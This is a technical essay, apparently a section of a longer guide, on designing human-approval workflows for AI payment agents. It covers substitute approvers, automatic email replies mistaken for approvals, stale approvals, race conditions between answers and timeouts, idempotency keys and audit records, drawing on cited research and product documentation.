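If a manager's substitute is a director who is also away, it is safer to send requests to a second substitute named by the manager than to the director's own substitute. The manager chose the director, and may not want the director's assistant to approve payments. Conga's contract and sales software allows up to three substitutes for each user, according to *Setting Up Backup or Delegate Approvers*. Sage Intacct can pass a request to the next member of an approval group if one member lacks the required permission, according to *2025 R1 PO delegation*, but this check would not catch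 a member who has permission and is on vacation.

If the manager and the director name each other as substitutes and are both away from the 10th to the 14th, software that follows every substitution will send the request back and forth between them, while software that follows only one will leave it with somebody who is away. Mutual cover should still be allowed, because it works well when the absences don't overlap. When someone sets up a substitution, the software should compare the dates and warn about the five working days without cover. It should also keep a list of the people it has tried for each request and stop if a name comes up again. The request then goes to another named person or waits for its deadline.

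### When the substitute asked for the payment

If an employee asks the agent to pay a supplier while standing in for the approving manager, the employee can approve their own request unless a further check prevents it.

The usual safeguard is to refuse an approval if the approver and the requester are the same person. An agent can accidentally defeat this check by submitting a payment under its own account, because the requester and approver then have different names even if the approver told the agent to make the payment. The workflow therefore has to record who asked the agent to act and compare that person with whoever answers. If a timer or an incoming invoice started the agent, there may be no such person, but the company can still bar anyone who created the supplier's record or changed its bank details from approving the payment.

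Copilot Studio's approval details always show the person who created the flow, because Microsoft wants to prevent anyone from faking the sender. The creator may have nothing to do with the invoice, and the details won't identify the requester unless the creator adds that person's name.

Substitution can also undermine a rule that two people must approve. If the department head covers for the finance manager, one person could give both approvals. Copilot Studio prevents this by not allowing an approver to appear again in a later stage, but Microsoft warns that the flow fails if a maker ignores this restriction. A maker who looks up substitutes automatically needs to check for duplicates first, or every large payment could fail while one approver is on vacation.

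### When the absence begins after the request

The manager's leave and the substitution both start on Saturday. The agent requests approval for the $12,000 payment at 6 p.m. on Friday, after the manager has gone home. If the product reroutes only new requests, this one stays with the manager for two weeks, while a request sent on Saturday morning goes to the substitute.

The manager could start the substitution at the end of the last working day, or reassign open requests before leaving. Neither helps if the manager falls ill. It is more reliable to have the software send all pending requests to the substitute, with their original deadlines, whenever a substitution begins.

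A similar problem arises when the approver returns. In Sage Intacct, a request that has moved to the substitute does not move back. If the substitute then goes on leave without answering it, the approver may be at work and still not see the request.

Few people register a substitute for ordinary weekends, so a company that wants requests answered then needs a duty rota. The agent can read the rota in the same way as a table of substitutes.

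### When an automatic reply looks like a decision

Microsoft's approvals kit sets up the substitute together with an automatic email reply. Suppose the manager's reply reads: "I'm away until 17 August. Approved suppliers can contact the accounts team." A payments agent that emails the manager and checks the response for the word "approved" would send the $12,000 without the manager's approval.

This is unlikely with Microsoft's standard approval emails, where people decide by pressing a button. A written reply is ordinary mail, and Microsoft requires the person to add the recipient by hand. Some other systems accept replies, including Salesforce's newer framework, where an email response can complete an approval step, according to the post *Salesforce Flow Approval Process on Orchestrations*. Agents that use a language model to read a mailbox may be at greater risk, because they are built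 to interpret loosely worded messages.

The software can prevent this mistake by accepting only an explicit approval that carries the request's ID. It should also ignore messages marked as automatic when it looks for decisions. The automatic reply is still useful because it shows that the manager is away, so the workflow can ask the substitute immediately. The workflow should take the substitute's name from the company's own table rather than from the email, because otherwise anyone who could forge the email could choose the approver.

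### How much a substitute has to know

Like escalation, substitution means fewer unanswered requests but often a less informed approver. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of waiting. Let *b* be the share of requests that are wrong, *H* the harm from approving a wrong one, and *L* the cost of delaying a sound one until the manager returns. The manager spots a wrong request with probability *d*₁ and the substitute with probability *d*₂. If the substitute answers every request promptly and approves all the sound ones, using a substitute costs less than waiting when

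*bH*(*d*₁ − *d*₂) < (1 − *b*)*L*.

Suppose 3 percent of requests are wrong, each is for $12,000, a late payment costs $50, and the manager spots 80 percent of the wrong ones. A substitute then has to spot at least 67 percent of them to be cheaper than waiting for the manager. One who spots half would cost the company $180 per request on average, against $120.50 for waiting. If lateness costs $500, even a substitute who approves everything is cheaper than waiting, although a company that accepts such a substitute has little reason to keep the approval step.

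The second and third substitutes on a list will often know less than the first. Each also adds an account that a fraudster could use to approve a payment, and may have more access than the job requires. In Onit's workflow software, a substitute gains access to all of the absent person's records, including sensitive ones (Nadeau, *Configuring the Out of Office/Delegate Feature*). A company can limit the risk by delegating only the power to approve payments to certain suppliers, up to a set amount. The substitute could then approve the regular electricity bill, while a first payment to a new supplier waits for the manager.

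## Whether a late approval still counts

Suppose the company gives the finance manager 14 days to answer. The agent requests approval for the $12,000 payment at 6 p.m. on Friday, 4 September, and the manager approves it on Wednesday the 16th, day 12. The approval meets the deadline, but by then a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand, or the supplier may have changed its bank details. In either case, the approval is stale because the facts behind the request changed before the manager gave it.

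If the manager answers on Monday the 21st instead, the request has already expired. Even if the invoice hasn't changed, people may have acted on the expiry by asking the finance director or telling the supplier to expect a delay. So before paying, the software has to check that the request is still open and that the facts in it are still true.

### How approvals go out of date

Facts can also change between the approval and the action. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it doesn't cover the new amount.

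Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a set of 66 tasks to study it in agents. Their three countermeasures together reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12 to 8 percent. Microsoft's two-flow method and other ways of storing requests for months leave much more time for facts to change.

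An approval's age alone is a poor guide to whether it is still valid. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied automated approvers in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and an online marketplace. Between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of correct approvals were no longer valid eight simulator steps later. In two of the systems, about 48 percent of all verdicts had changed after a single step, and waiting longer made little difference. In the marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5 percent after one step to 32.7 percent after eight. Simulator steps can't be converted into the days a manager takes to answer, but the results suggest that a shorter deadline can't replace checking the facts.

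### Resuming exactly what the manager approved

Pan and Hou's Agent-First Tool API, published in May 2026, resumes from its saved snapshot after an approval so that the parameters can't change. If a manager approved a $12,000 transfer to a particular account, the agent can't send $15,000 or choose another account.

European payment law similarly requires the code that a customer enters to confirm a payment to be linked to the amount and the payee, so nobody can use it for a different transaction, according to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). Some agent software links approvals to actions less strictly. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that version 1.4.4 of LangChain's approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, and that version 1.47.0 of the OpenHands toolkit runs every pending action once somebody confirms. OpenAI's Agents SDK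 is stricter and ties each decision to the call's ID and a fingerprint of its arguments.

A snapshot preserves the old facts along with the approved parameters. If a colleague paid the invoice on day 8, an agent that resumes on day 12 pays it again. If the supplier has moved to another bank, the money goes to the old account. Pan and Hou's software checks the agent's permissions before the approval gate, and they describe no second check after it. An agent that lost its right to make payments on day 10 might therefore still make this one. The software does compare the result with the agent's intention after the action, but the money has left by then, and the comparison would find no mismatch because the agent intended to pay $12,000.

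Pan and Hou don't report testing how their design handles an approval that arrives after the facts have changed. They measured an agent's task completion, which rose from 32 of 50 tasks with ordinary interfaces to 44 with theirs, and counted unnecessary escalations among 1,247 calls.

### Evaluating the action again

In *Faramesh*, published in January 2026, an approval only adds a fact to the system's state. The software then evaluates the action again under the current rules and can permit, defer or deny it. If the company blocked the supplier on day 9, the manager's approval on day 12 doesn't override the block. A permit can also have an expiry time, after which the software must evaluate the action again.

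The argument for this design is that a manager who clicks "Approve" is answering the question on the screen. The manager probably doesn't know that the invoice has been settled, and shouldn't have to investigate before each click. *Right to History* has a similar rule, under which the software resubmits the original action from the start after an approval and rechecks the agent's status and permissions. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) also requires a fresh evaluation. In its example, somebody revokes a permission during the wait, and the action must then fail even if the evidence it was waiting for has arrived.

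A second evaluation catches only the changes that its rules and data cover. *Faramesh* advises against looking up outside information during an evaluation, so somebody has to load it beforehand. If the colleague paid through the bank's website and nobody recorded the payment in the accounts, the invoice still looks unpaid. A change of bank details will also pass unless a rule compares the current bank account with the one the manager saw.

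*Faramesh* reports more relevant tests than Pan and Hou do. The software blocked all 50,000 attempts to use a permit issued under outdated rules. But the simulated approvals arrived in around 50 milliseconds, and the tests don't cover a manager who answers after 12 days, when the invoice has changed. According to the paper, facts can still change between the last check and the action, and preventing this completely would mean locking everything the decision depends on.

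### Fixed parameters and a fresh check

The two methods work well together. The approval fixes what the agent may do, and a check immediately before the action determines whether the agent may still do it. *Faramesh* partly does this already, because each permit is valid only for one exact action. The table assumes that the company's rules and data cover the change.

| What has changed by day 12 | Snapshot only | Fresh check only | Both |
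|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pays $12,000 | Pays $12,000 | Pays $12,000 |
| The agent has mistakenly raised its request to $15,000 | Pays $12,000 | May pay $15,000 | Pays $12,000 |
| A colleague has paid the invoice | Pays again | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| The supplier has new bank details | Pays the old account | May pay the new account | Stops and asks again |
| The company has blocked the supplier | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

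*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a combined design called EffectMatch, which ties the approved change to the current state of the records and to a single use. For changes inside a database, it can also lock the relevant tables from the check until the change is final, so the records can't change in between. A company can't lock its supplier's or bank's records this way, so for a payment the check should come as late as possible.

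The company also has to decide which changes matter. Bhadane and colleagues record every fact that a decision used, and a change to any of them cancels the permission to proceed, even if the fact is later changed back. This is sensible for bank details, since an account number that changed twice in a week should be checked again. They also tested treating every change in the case as relevant. In five cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, that caused 74 repeat evaluations and five unnecessary cancellations, while checking only the relevant facts caused none.

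In a larger test with 42 scripted cases, Bhadane and colleagues' design detected all 15 stale approvals. It stopped 14 of the actions, but in the other case the facts changed after the action had started, so the software had to compensate for it afterwards. The version without a recheck carried out all 15 actions. The comparison was bound to favor the design, because the researchers wrote the cases themselves and deliberately left the recheck out of the other version.

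The drawback was more work for people, who had to review 14 of the 43 actions instead of 5. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many repeat requests lead people to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. The company could reduce the number of requests by letting the manager approve a range, such as any amount up to $12,000 to the same account. If the supplier then took $200 off the invoice, the agent could pay without asking again.

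### When an answer and a timeout collide

A different problem arises if the manager answers at almost the same moment as the deadline. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which of two programs gets there first. Without protection, it could go like this:

1. At 5:59:59 p.m. on 18 September, the manager clicks "Approve". The program that handles the click reads the request's record and finds it pending.
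2. At 6:00:00, the timer runs out. The program that handles timeouts reads the same record and also finds it pending.
3. The first program marks the request as approved and sends the payment.
4. The second program marks the request as expired and tells the agent that nobody answered.

The payment has gone out, but the record lists the request as expired. If the agent now asks the finance director for approval and gets it, the company pays twice.

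The first protection is to allow each request only one final state. A pending request can become approved, refused, expired or canceled, and then it can't change again. The software enforces this with a version number that increases each time the record changes. A program may save its change only if the number is the same as when it read the record. Suppose two programs read version 7. The first to save creates version 8, and the second must stop because the record is no longer at version 7. The database has to compare the number and save the change as one indivisible step, or another program could change the record between the comparison and the save.

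Each program must save its result before acting on it. Otherwise, the approval program could send a payment before the version check rejects its result. The company also has to choose which time to use for the answer. The simplest choice is when the server saves it, because a click at 5:59:59 may take several seconds to arrive.

*Faramesh* uses a version of this method and tested it under load. When 64 programs together submitted the same action a million times, the action never ran twice. In another test, 500 programs waited for one approval and all received the same result.

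The version check protects the company's record but can't show whether the bank received the payment. If the connection fails after the software sends the instruction, the payment may have gone through even though no confirmation arrived. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) stresses that a timeout like this doesn't mean the payment failed, and that repeating the instruction can charge someone twice.

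The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label the software reuses whenever it resends the same instruction. If the bank has already carried out an instruction with that key, it returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again. This works only if the bank supports such keys and the software always sends one. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one protocol for purchases by agents requires a key through its ordinary web interface but not through its MCP interface, where a repeated request could cause a second payment.

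The key also has to last as long as the approval might take. Pan and Hou's tools store keys for 24 hours by default. Suppose an employee asks the agent about the same invoice on day 5, and the director approves that second request. When the manager approves the original on day 12, the tool no longer has the key and pays again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds its keys partly from the period in which the agent acts, so a retry in a later period would get a new key and be treated as a new payment. A key based on the invoice number avoids this. Jones suggests combining the ID of the process, its stage and the action.

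EffectMatch adds a single-use approval. The software marks the approval as used before it sends anything, and the approval stays used even if the software then crashes. When Zhang and colleagues removed this protection, a repeated request caused a second effect in all 20 runs. But a crash between marking the approval and sending the payment can leave the invoice unpaid with no valid approval, so somebody has to check with the bank and, if necessary, ask the manager again.

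None of these protections would catch the payment the colleague made by hand, because it has a different key or none. Only checking the invoice again can prevent that duplicate.

### Work the agent does while it waits

An agent that works on other tasks while a request is pending, as in Pan and Hou's design, can itself change the facts the request was based on.

While a payment awaits approval, the agent's other work can make it unnecessary. The agent might find on day 6 that the supplier owes the company a $12,000 credit and use it to settle the invoice. Or, if the goods turn out to be damaged and the agent disputes the invoice on day 7, an approval on day 12 would pay a bill that the company is contesting. In Pan and Hou's description, the approval resumes the suspended action directly, and the agent considers the result the next time it plans. The agent may therefore discover the conflict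 only after the payment.

To prevent this, the software can link each pending request to the records it depends on, and show those requests to the agent before the agent changes a record. An agent that disputes an invoice should withdraw the pending payment in the same step. It's safe to let agents withdraw their own requests, because withdrawing a request only prevents an action. Changing a request requires a new approval, for example if the agent wants to pay $9,000 after the dispute.

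The agent can also spend the money on other work while the manager decides. To prevent this, a company could reserve the $12,000 from its payment budget when the request goes out, as *Right to History* does with its agents' budgets.

Another approach is to limit what the agent can do after it gets an answer. Conductor's *Agent approval*, documentation for an open-source workflow product, describes an agent that resumes the same run after an approval, so it can't plan a different action. This holds the agent to what the manager approved, but the payment still needs a fresh check because other work at the company may have affected it during the wait.

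### What the manager sees after the deadline

If the manager clicks "Approve" on Monday, 21 September, the screen should show that the request expired on Friday at 6 p.m. and that the payment hasn't gone out. It should also have a button to create a new request, which would show the current amount, account and invoice status. If nothing has changed, the manager needs only one more click. Jones also recommends testing that a late answer can't reopen a canceled process.

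Asking the manager again is safer than accepting the late click, because the manager is looking at a two-week-old request and may not know that the director has refused a newer one. Asking again takes seconds, and a wrong payment might be impossible to recover. Some people would still rather have the software accept the click, since the manager clearly wants to pay.

The makers of an approval screen may have to write their own message for a manager who answers late. In Step Functions, a late answer produces a TaskTimedOut error, which according to AWS means either that the token has expired or that the task has already closed. The manager would want to know which, because a closed task might mean that somebody else approved the payment.

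The screen a manager sees after the deadline is more urgent under a fail-open default. The money went out on Friday, so clicking "Approve" on Monday changes nothing, but a manager who clicks "Reject" may have spotted a forgery. The screen should show that the payment has gone out and give the phone number of someone who can try to recall it.

### What the record has to keep

An auditor who asks why the supplier wasn't paid needs to know whether a person or a timer made the decision. For the expired request, the record might look like this:

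| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request sent | 4 September, 6:00 p.m. |
| Deadline | 18 September, 6:00 p.m. |
| Final state | Expired |
| Decided by | Timer |
| Decision saved | 18 September, 6:00 p.m. |
| Result | Payment not sent |
| Later answers | Finance manager clicked "Approve" on 21 September, 9:14 a.m.; no effect |

The record needs separate fields for the deadline and the time of the decision, because the two can differ by days in products such as Agno, which applies a timeout only when another program calls it. The record should also include the manager's late approval, since it shows that the manager didn't object to the payment.

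The decision records in *Faramesh* contain the action, the version of the rules, a fingerprint of the system's state, the outcome and the time. They have no separate field for who or what decided. An auditor would have to find the saved state behind the fingerprint to tell a denial caused by a timeout from a manager's refusal.

When a person does decide, the record should also preserve what they saw. *Guarded Commits* (2026) stores a copy of the information on the screen and the version of the software that displayed it. If the bank details changed on day 10 and the manager approved the payment on day 12, that copy would show whether the screen still had the old account number. It can't capture what the manager learned elsewhere, such as in a phone call with the supplier, so the approval screen should have a comment field.
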